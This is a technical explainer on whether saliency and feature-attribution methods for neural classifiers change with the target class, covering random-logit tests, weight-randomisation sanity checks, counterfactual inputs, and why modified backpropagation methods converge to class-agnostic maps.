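# Class sensitivity of explanation methods for classifiers, and how counterfactual inputs test it

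## Classifiers, explanations and what class sensitivity means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by breed of dog, film reviews into favourable and hostile ones, or loan applications into accepted and refused. Many classifiers are now neural networks, often with many millions of learned weights, and people can't tell directly from those weights why the network classified one photograph as a boxer and another as a bull mastiff. Explanation methods try to show why. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a time step) a number for its contribution to one class. For images, researchers draw these numbers as a heatmap called a saliency map.

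Each heatmap explains a particular class. A photograph of a cat beside a dog contains evidence for both animals, so the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" should highlight different places, but some methods produce almost the same heatmap for both. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used Guided Backpropagation to explain such a photograph, and the maps for the tiger cat and the boxer were nearly identical. Such methods lack class sensitivity, which requires an explanation to change when the class changes and the evidence for the two classes differs. Researchers test for class sensitivity either by keeping the input and changing the class, or by changing the input until the predicted class changes.

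### Logits, probabilities and the target class

For an input x, a classifier computes a raw score for each class c, called the logit f_c(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k). The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability.

The target class is the class whose score an explanation is meant to explain. Whoever runs the method chooses it, and they usually choose the predicted class. But a doctor might want to know what in a scan counts towards the second most likely diagnosis.

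Attribution methods mostly work on the logit, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses it throughout. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other logits. The probability therefore mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the rest.

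A toy classifier with two classes and three features makes the difference concrete. Let

f_A = 2x₁ + x₃ and f_B = 2x₂ + x₃,

and take the input x = (1, 0.5, 1). The logits are 3 and 2, so the classifier predicts A with a probability of about 73%. Feature x₁ counts only towards A, x₂ only towards B, and x₃ towards both equally. The gradient of the logit f_A, meaning its rate of change with respect to each feature, is (2, 0, 1). The gradient of the probability P_A is about (0.39, −0.39, 0). Here x₃ has vanished, because raising it lifts both logits by the same amount. And since the two probabilities add up to one, the gradient of P_B is the same list with the signs reversed. A heatmap that shows only magnitudes would then be identical for A and B, although the gradient itself is perfectly correct. A test of class sensitivity has to fix which score it explains before its result means anything.

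### How the common methods assign credit

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the target logit with respect to each pixel and keep the absolute value, |∂f_c/∂x_i|, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value, x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the plain gradient a local attribution, which describes how tiny changes to a feature affect the score, and the product a global attribution, which describes how much the feature adds to the current score. In the toy classifier, x₂ has a derivative of 2 for class B but contributes only 1, since its value is 0.5.

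Both methods look at the slope at a single point, and the slope can be zero where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise (many networks apply this function at every layer). From x = 0 to x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the derivative at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit. Integrated Gradients, their remedy, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline input x′, for instance a black image, to the actual input:

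(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the one-variable case, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution for x is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise. The attributions always add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), which is called completeness.

Two other methods alter the backward pass that computes a network's derivatives. Guided Backpropagation changes the rule at each ReLU so that a signal passes back only if the unit was active for this input and the signal is positive. Its pictures are crisp, but the target class hardly affects them, for reasons the next section explains. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts from the target logit and distributes it backwards as "relevance". In the basic rule, unit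 k passes its relevance R_k to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit i receives R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk from unit k, where a stands for activations and w for weights. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The paper defines LRP by such constraints rather than by a single formula, so several rules share the name and may behave differently.

Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, which slides many small filters over an image and records where each one responds. Selvaraju and colleagues take the response grid A^k of each filter k in a late layer. They weight it by α_k, the average derivative of the target logit with respect to the grid's values, and compute ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k). The ReLU keeps only positive evidence for the class. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and has to be enlarged to the size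 of the image.

The remaining methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers a feature or a patch and records the fall in the score. If it replaces a single feature with zero, the fall is f_c(x) − f_c(x with x_i = 0). LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. The way the copies are drawn determines which neighbourhood of the input the explanation describes. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time in some order, records how much the target score changes when feature i is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. Implementations approximate this average because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. They must also decide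 how to score an input with missing features. Sarpong and Commey describe two standard answers, filling in the missing features from a reference distribution or conditioning on the features present, which agree only when the features are independent.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduces Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a region instead of scoring pixels. For a given area, it finds the smooth mask that keeps the target score highest when everything outside the mask is blurred. It then looks for the smallest area at which the score still reaches a chosen level, such as the original image's score.

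Most of these distinctions disappear on a linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, a standard version of LRP and one-feature occlusion all coincide there, given a zero baseline. The toy classifier is linear, so all four give (2, 0, 1) for class A and (0, 1, 1) for class B. Shapley values with the same baseline also agree, because adding a feature changes the logit by the same amount whichever features were added before it. The methods can disagree when the model is non-linear. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they concede that a preference for either is somewhat subjective. Class sensitivity requires only that the numbers depend on the class where they should, which is a weaker requirement than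 agreement on the right numbers.

### When two explanations ought to differ

Much of the difficulty is in deciding where explanations should differ. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) makes the requirement conditional. If the input features that contribute to two outputs differ, the explanations of those outputs should differ too. The requirement doesn't apply when the contributing features are the same.

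The toy classifier shows both situations. At (1, 0.5, 1), the evidence for A and B differs, so a method that returned the same list for both would be wrong about at least one of them. The two correct lists still overlap, because the correct value for x₃ is 1 in both. At (0, 0, 1), only x₃ contributes, and gradient times input correctly gives (0, 0, 1) for both classes. Someone who saw only the heatmaps could not tell this case from a method that ignores the class.

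Khakzar and colleagues also define a null feature for class c as one whose presence or absence leaves the score of c unchanged in every combination with the other features. With n features, there are 2^(n−1) combinations to check, since a feature can affect the score in some combinations and not in others. In the example, x₂ is null for A and active for B, while the reverse holds for x₁. A test can therefore count any credit to x₂ in an explanation of A as an error, whatever the map for B looks like.

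With ordinary photographs, nobody has that knowledge in advance. Khakzar and colleagues point out that natural images don't guarantee that a model uses different features for different classes. A network might recognise two breeds of terrier by largely the same fur and ears. Other work leaves out the condition that the features differ. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), for instance, expects class-discriminative maps from any sound attribution. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes comparing the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores, reasoning that such distant classes seldom rest on the same regions. That makes the condition more likely to hold, but it is still an assumption about the network.

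According to the same work, low similarity between the two maps is necessary but not sufficient for a good method. A generator that drew a new random heatmap for each class would score excellently. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the two maps will look different, either. In the toy case, complete attributions must add up to 3 for A and 2 for B, so the two lists cannot be equal. But (1, 1, 1) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) meet this requirement, and they look identical once software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum.

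### Switching the target and flipping the prediction

A target-switch test keeps the input fixed and compares the explanations for two target classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) use the two classes that the model ranks highest for an image and measure how much the most salient pixels overlap. They distinguish this from an older test by Adebayo and colleagues, which scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the map changes. The older test compares two models rather than two classes within one model, so it can show that a map depends on the weights but not that it depends on the class.

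A prediction-flip test instead changes the input until the predicted class changes, then examines how the explanation changes. In the toy classifier, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 1.25 is enough to flip the prediction from A to B, because the logit of B rises to 3.5 while that of A stays at 3.

| | x = (1, 0.5, 1) | x = (1, 1.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3.5 |
| Predicted class | A | B |
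| Gradient of f_A | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Gradient of f_B | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Gradient times input, target A | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Gradient times input, target B | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2.5, 1) |

The plain gradient passes the target-switch test in either column, since (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) differ exactly where they should. But the gradient of each logit does not change across the flip, so the test based on the flip detects no class sensitivity. A method that merely copied the input as its explanation would get the opposite results. Its output would change across the flip, from (1, 0.5, 1) to (1, 1.25, 1), but would always be the same for A and B.

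How the explanation changes depends on which target the tester uses after the flip. If the target follows the prediction, the gradient goes from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), entirely because the target switched. If the target stays at A, even gradient times input does not change, which is correct because x₂ is a null feature for A and the flip came entirely from the change in B's score. The tests on reworded text bear on whether a flipped prediction must change an explanation at all.

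Part of the problem is that a prediction depends on a comparison of logits, while the usual explanation concerns only one logit. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation Through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) instead measure the relevance of a set of features S by the size of the smallest change, confined to S, that alters the predicted class. In the example, raising x₂ alone by just over 0.5 alters the class, as does lowering x₁ alone by just over 0.5. x₃ is evidence for A and contributes a third of A's logit, but changing it alone never alters the class because it doesn't favour A over B.

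A contrastive explanation explains why the model favours one named class over another. Here it would apply gradient times input to the difference f_A − f_B = 2x₁ − 2x₂, giving (2, −1, 0) before the flip and (2, −2.5, 0) after it, with totals of 1 and −0.5. The total changes sign with the flip because the difference leaves out part of A's logit. Hsieh and colleagues get a similar kind of explanation by requiring the changed input to be classified as a particular class t, so that their measure explains why the model chose class y instead of t.

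### Counterfactual inputs and adversarial examples

Flip tests need inputs from the other side of the decision boundary, and two lines of research produce them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to tell a refused loan applicant, for example, that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find such a change, they hold the model fixed and search for an input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired output, d is a distance measure, and λ is a weight that they increase until the output is close enough to y′. A change like this to an input, usually as small as possible, is a counterfactual perturbation.

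Finding counterfactuals is nearly the same problem as finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would keep the label while the classifier changes it. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They note, however, that in practice attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas a helpful explanation alters a few, and that attacked images seem to lie just outside the space of real images.

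Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to semantics, since a person can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in scattered pixel values. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

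Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two concepts are distinct. A digit classifier that is never wrong would have no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it. It would still have counterfactuals, such as the nearest picture to a given 3 that it labels 9, which would really be a 9. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be slightly further away and still work. In his loan example, an applicant could get credit by earning €5,000 more and having one loan fewer, or by claiming two pets she does not own.

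This seems right about the concepts, but it doesn't change the search procedure. The formula contains no true label, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of solution. Whether (1, 1.25, 1) is an adversarial example depends on whether a person would call it a B, which can't be determined from the logits. For images, Freiesleben expects the search to return mostly misclassified inputs. The training data cover a small fraction of all possible images, and the classes lie far apart within that fraction, so the nearest input with a different predicted label is probably unlike anything in the training data. To test how an explanation responds to new evidence rather than to a misclassification, a tester needs the true label from outside the model.

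### Max-sensitivity and the clash of names

Much of the literature treats "sensitivity" as a fault. The term has several definitions, and the ones described here do not compare two classes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys mathematical definitions of explanation properties and finds that papers use the same word for different quantities and different words for the same one. It groups sensitivity with robustness, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for two axioms. Under Sensitivity(a), if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature must receive some credit. Under Sensitivity(b), a variable on which the function does not depend must receive none. Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, requires the attributions of any n features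 to add up to the drop in the score when those features are removed.

The likeliest source of confusion is max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. For an explanation Φ of a model f at input x, and a radius r, it is

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity metric records the largest change in the explanation that a small change of input can cause. Lower values are better because they indicate a more stable explanation. A constant explanation, the same heatmap for every input and every class, scores zero, yet it fails any target-switch test in which the evidence differs between classes. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the constant explanation is vacuous, and they pair the metric with a second one, infidelity. Infidelity compares the changes in the classifier's score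 that an explanation implies with those that perturbing the input actually causes, and a constant map will generally do badly on it.

In the toy classifier, the plain gradient also has a max-sensitivity of zero for both classes at any radius, so the metric does not distinguish it from the constant map. Gradient times input scores 2r for either class. With r = 0.75, the score for target B is 1.5, and one input that reaches this maximum is (1, 1.25, 1), the input that flips the prediction. The explanation changed there because the contribution of x₂ rose from 1 to 2.5, but the metric counts all of this correct change as instability. A sensible radius is small enough that the evidence stays roughly the same within it.

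## Explaining a random class: the failure of modified backpropagation

Some explanation methods draw nearly the same saliency map whichever class the user asks about, and researchers noticed this years before they could explain it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied methods that run a convolutional network backwards, from one chosen unit to the image. These included the plain gradient, the older DeconvNet, and a hybrid of the two that works much like Guided Backpropagation. The backward pass reuses information from the forward pass, such as which ReLUs were active and which position in each small neighbourhood held the maximum that a max-pooling layer kept. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this information fixed and changed the starting point from the most active unit to a random unit, then to a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures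 barely changed, particularly when the backward pass started from deep layers.

They concluded that the gradient and the hybrid highlight whatever foreground object the network detects, regardless of which class unit is selected. That makes the maps useful for finding objects. On 4,276 photographs, a standard segmentation algorithm guided by gradient maps labelled 82.8% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 84.4% for a method that needed far more annotation. The same algorithm reached 79.0% with a fixed blob in place of the map.

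Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, reached a different conclusion about the plain gradient. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version, and computed maps for two random logits of each photograph. On VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. When a tiny adversarial change made the network classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal and the other two hardly changed. The two papers' results probably reflect different aspects of the same maps. A gradient map may be brightest around the main object for any class while its fine detail varies with the class, and a pixel-by-pixel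 distance is sensitive to that detail.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They successively randomised a trained network's weights from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

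The gradient and Grad-CAM responded to all these changes. Guided Backpropagation hardly responded to random weights, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

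Because these checks compare two models rather than two classes, a method can pass them and still fail a target-switch test. Summing the gradients of all the logits would give a map that depends on weights throughout the network but is the same for every class. At the last layer, however, the two kinds of test are nearly the same. The target class affects a backward pass only by determining which row of last-layer weights is used. Switching the target replaces that row with another trained row, while randomising the last layer replaces it with a random one. If a map does not change when the row is randomised, it is unlikely to change when a different trained row is used.

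### The random-logit test

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran both tests on a wider range of methods in *When Explanations Lie*. They concentrated on modified backpropagation methods, which replace the gradient's backward rules with their own. In the random-logit test, they computed one map for an image's true class and another for a logit chosen at random. They measured the maps' similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images.

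The experiments used 200 validation images and three networks. The smallest network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with shortcut connections around its blocks. The methods fell into two groups.

| Method | Backward rule | SSIM, true class against random class |
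|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Passes back positive contributions only | Very close to 1 |
| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weights by estimated signal patterns | Very close to 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Removes negative or small backward signals | Very close to 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Lets positive and negative relevance mix | 0.4 to 0.8 |
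| Basic LRP rule | Passes back contributions of both signs | 0.4 to 0.8 |

A random ImageNet class rarely has much in common with the true class, so a similarity close to 1 between their explanation maps is strong evidence of a fault in the method. Low similarity is weaker evidence that the method works, since maps of random noise would also score low.

In one example, Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only version of LRP on VGG-16 to explain the same image first as a Persian cat and then as a King Charles spaniel. The two maps were nearly identical. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1, they found that the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 norm) was 0.000371, where a single pixel could have contributed as much as 1.

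Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so it is easy to blame an odd map on the network rather than the explanation method. Images in the standard collections usually show a single object, which hides the problem. The problem may also hardly matter for some uses. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, so a brain scan contains little conflicting evidence for a map to separate.

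### Why the maps converge

LRP has two parameters, α and β, which weight positive and negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0 only the positive ones count, and this is the z⁺ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use. Of the relevance at unit j, the rule gives unit i in the layer below the share

Z_ij = [a_i w_ij]⁺ / Σ_h [a_h w_hj]⁺,

where [·]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero and the other symbols are those of the basic rule. No share is negative, and the shares from each unit j add up to 1.

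If each layer's shares form a matrix with one column for each upper unit, the relevance of the lower layer is that matrix times the relevance of the upper layer. For a network with n layers, the map for class k is therefore

Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Z_n e_k f_k,

where f_k is the logit and e_k is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. The matrices depend on the image and the weights but not on k. So the map for class k is simply column k of the product Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Z_n, multiplied by the logit.

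Multiplying non-negative matrices makes the columns of the product more and more alike. Every column of Z₁Z₂ is a mixture of the columns of Z₁ in non-negative amounts, so its direction lies somewhere between theirs. The next layer mixes these columns again, which narrows the range of directions further. Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions an infinite product of such matrices has rank one, so every column is a multiple of a single vector c. The map for each class is then c times some number. Software rescales maps before displaying them, so all classes get the same picture, with the colours reversed where that number is negative.

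Suppose there are two classes and every layer has the matrix [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]. Class A starts as (1, 0) and class B as (0, 1). The table shows both vectors as they pass down through three layers, for this matrix and for a rotation, [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], which has a negative entry.

| Layers passed | Non-negative matrix: A and B | Cosine of the angle | Rotation: A and B | Cosine of the angle |
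|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 | (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 | (−0.28, 0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 | (−0.936, 0.352) and (−0.352, −0.936) | 0 |

With the non-negative matrix, the gap between the two entries shrinks fivefold at every layer, and after ten layers it would be about one ten-millionth. The last layer, where the network separates one class from another, has little effect on this. If it sent (5, 1) into the three layers instead of (1, 0), the result would be (3.016, 2.984), six times as large but still almost evenly split. By contrast, the rotation keeps the two vectors at right angles however many layers follow. Like the rotation, the matrices behind the plain gradient contain negative entries, and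 Sixt and colleagues report no such collapse for the plain gradient.

Non-negative matrices alone do not guarantee convergence. The identity matrix is non-negative, but it copies each unit's relevance straight down and so keeps the classes separate however many times it is applied. The theorem excludes it by requiring that the matrices' limit have no all-zero column and no two orthogonal columns. According to Sixt and colleagues, fully connected layers meet these conditions. In a convolutional layer whose filters cover only one position, convergence happens separately at each position in the image because the filters do not mix positions. Larger filters overlap, which spreads the convergence across the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers do.

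The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16. To measure how fast convergence happens, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

### Measuring the convergence

For real networks they devised a metric called cosine similarity convergence. They choose a layer, replace its relevance with random numbers, and propagate these down to the input by the method's usual rules. Then they repeat this with different random numbers. At each layer on the way down they compute the cosine of the angle between the two results,

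u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which approaches 1 as the method loses the difference between its two starting points. Each of the 200 images got five random vectors, or 1,000 paths in all. The network itself stays exactly as it was trained, so objections to random weights don't apply to this test.

All the modified methods except DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The z⁺ rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median exceeded 0.999999 even in the small CIFAR-10 network. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Its matrices can contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Sixt and colleagues relied partly on measurements of one set of patterns to explain its behaviour. The basic LRP rule did not converge. It equals gradient times input in a network of ReLU, linear and max-pooling layers, and Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient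 method.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the target logit for the actual input and the logit for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but each can affect the other. A unit's positive relevance is the sum of positive relevance passed through positive weights and negative relevance passed through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange mattered by removing it, so that positive relevance travelled only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z⁺ rule. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they predicted the result from their theory and changed only the part of the method that should matter according to it.

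### Guided Backpropagation fails differently

Guided Backpropagation uses the network's signed weights, so its failure must have a different cause. Nie and colleagues traced it to the ReLU that the method adds to the backward pass. The filters that respond to a patch of the image all point roughly towards that patch, because the forward ReLU would otherwise have switched them off. The plain gradient sums these filters with positive and negative weights that depend on the class. Guided Backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, and the sum of the many that remain looks like the patch because they all point roughly towards it.

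For example, suppose a patch (1, 0) activates four filters, (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Class A weights them 1, 1, −1, −1 and class B weights them −1, −1, 1, 1. The gradient is (−0.4, 0) for A and (0.4, 0) for B, so it correctly shows that the patch counts against A and for B. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the first two filters for A and the last two for B, which gives (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0), both equal to the patch after rescaling.

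Nie and colleagues proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the whole input, whichever class is the target. Small filters reduce the number needed, because each has to match only a few pixels. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand is enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced the input less well than a convolutional one with 64 filters. DeconvNet recovers the image only if the network also has max-pooling.

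In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The first layer mostly detects edges, so flat areas drop out, and higher layers drop more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that any two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar distributions of weights, and so send back nearly the same picture. Adding up these pictures with different positive weights for each class changes the map very little, even though the missing areas make it look as if the network had picked out the parts that matter for the class.

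Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. Sixt and colleagues traced this partly to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. The maps do depend on the early layers, and Nie and colleagues got a blurry map when they randomised only the first layer. But the maps still don't depend on the later layers, where the class enters.

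### Attempts to restore the class

The most obvious fix is to let some negative relevance through, which LRP does when β is above zero, as long as α − β = 1. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, LRP still converged with the usual choice of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisy.

Another approach uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and one of the converging rules in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps change when the weights are randomized. But Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers could only brighten or darken regions of the map, not bring out different details within them. On ResNet-50, whose late convolutional layers have a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, the convergence still spread across the whole image.

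*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) had already reported that LRP's maps did not discriminate between classes. Its remedy, Contrastive LRP, makes one map from the target logit and another from all the other logits combined. It scales each map to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) describes the other logits as a "dual virtual concept", the opposite of the target.

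In the two-class example, the subtraction gives (0.008, 0) for A and (0, 0.008) for B. Once rescaled, these maps are as different as two maps can be and would pass any target-switch test. But the remainder they come from is less than 2% of the original values, and each further layer shrinks it fivefold. In a network with more units, the differences may also grow similar to one another, because some patterns fade more slowly than others. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not solve the convergence problem. They also reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that missing ReLU masks and pooling information were to blame.

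The subtraction can also credit the wrong input feature. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) shows this in a small network where the penalties from two other classes cancel all the relevance of a hidden unit that supports the target. A target-switch test would not reveal this error, because the maps for different classes could still differ.

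### Objections to the randomisation checks

Several researchers have questioned the tests themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of weight randomisation depends on the images and the task. The study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One model learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so it was known which object each map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the modified checks, as the plain gradient did.

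This is consistent with Guided Backpropagation's failure on random logits. The shape model and the digit model have different convolutional filters, which determine the patches it recovers. Its maps can therefore differ between two models and still be the same for every class within one of them. They might help show which object a model was trained to recognise, but they would not show why the model predicted one digit rather than another.

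*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and all the tested methods with unmodified gradients responded to weight randomisation, but its results varied with the randomisation technique. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reports a finding by Binder and colleagues that randomisation checks and tests that mask the highest-scoring features rank explanation methods differently. Binder and colleagues argued that top-down randomisation tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so strongly active units continue to dominate the map. The random-logit test avoids these objections because it changes no weights.

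Weight randomisation has nevertheless become a standard check. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, and some of the earlier surveys they compare treat randomisation as a separate category. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. This conclusion is too strong, because a map that ignored the class could also change that much when the weights are randomised.

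### Information used instead of a score

Zheng and colleagues give one explanation for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, the z⁺ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All four remove negative terms during the backward pass. The remaining terms point towards the input, so the map aligns with the image, and alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. They prove the basic result for one hidden layer with random weights, under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues needed. On VGG-16, the cosine between map and image rose as they applied the modified rules to more layers. They conclude that these maps show which input information the model used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for individual pixels.

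Their account differs from the rank-one theorem in its predictions about changes to the upper layers. Under their account, deleting weights should damage the map, but random weights should leave it intact because a sum of many random vectors on the input's side still aligns with the input. To test this, Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the input connections in a fully connected layer and only one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas replacing the weights with random ones had left them largely unchanged.

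This is a fair point against the view that nothing in the upper layers can affect the map, but a weaker one against the rank-one account. Convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so cutting nearly all the connections above them could darken whole regions of a map without making it depend on the class. The newer account's advantage is its scope, because the theorem cannot explain Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad, which do not multiply non-negative matrices.

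It doesn't make the maps class-sensitive, though. If a map approximates the part of the image that reaches the active units, it will be much the same for the cat and for the spaniel. But it does change how one can use the map. Zheng and colleagues compared maps that start from different layers to find where a network went wrong. In one photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, colour and background faded from layer to layer while a drain and a human figure became more prominent, and the network classified the image as a "tub". They also fed maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images. The classifier was more often right about an original image when it assigned the same class to the image and its map.

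### Attention rollout has no target class

Some explanation methods for transformers cannot pass a target-switch test because they don't take a target class as input. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in layers. Attention weights in each layer determine how much every patch draws on the others. An extra position, the class token, collects information from the patches, and a final classifier turns it into logits. One such method, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all the layers, essentially by multiplying their matrices, to estimate how much each patch influenced the class token.

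Rollout's calculation stops before the final classifier, where the classes first separate, so Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, call it class-agnostic. It produces the same map for the true class and a random class, with an SSIM of exactly 1 for any image and any weights. It could still easily pass a weight-randomisation check, because random weights change the attention.

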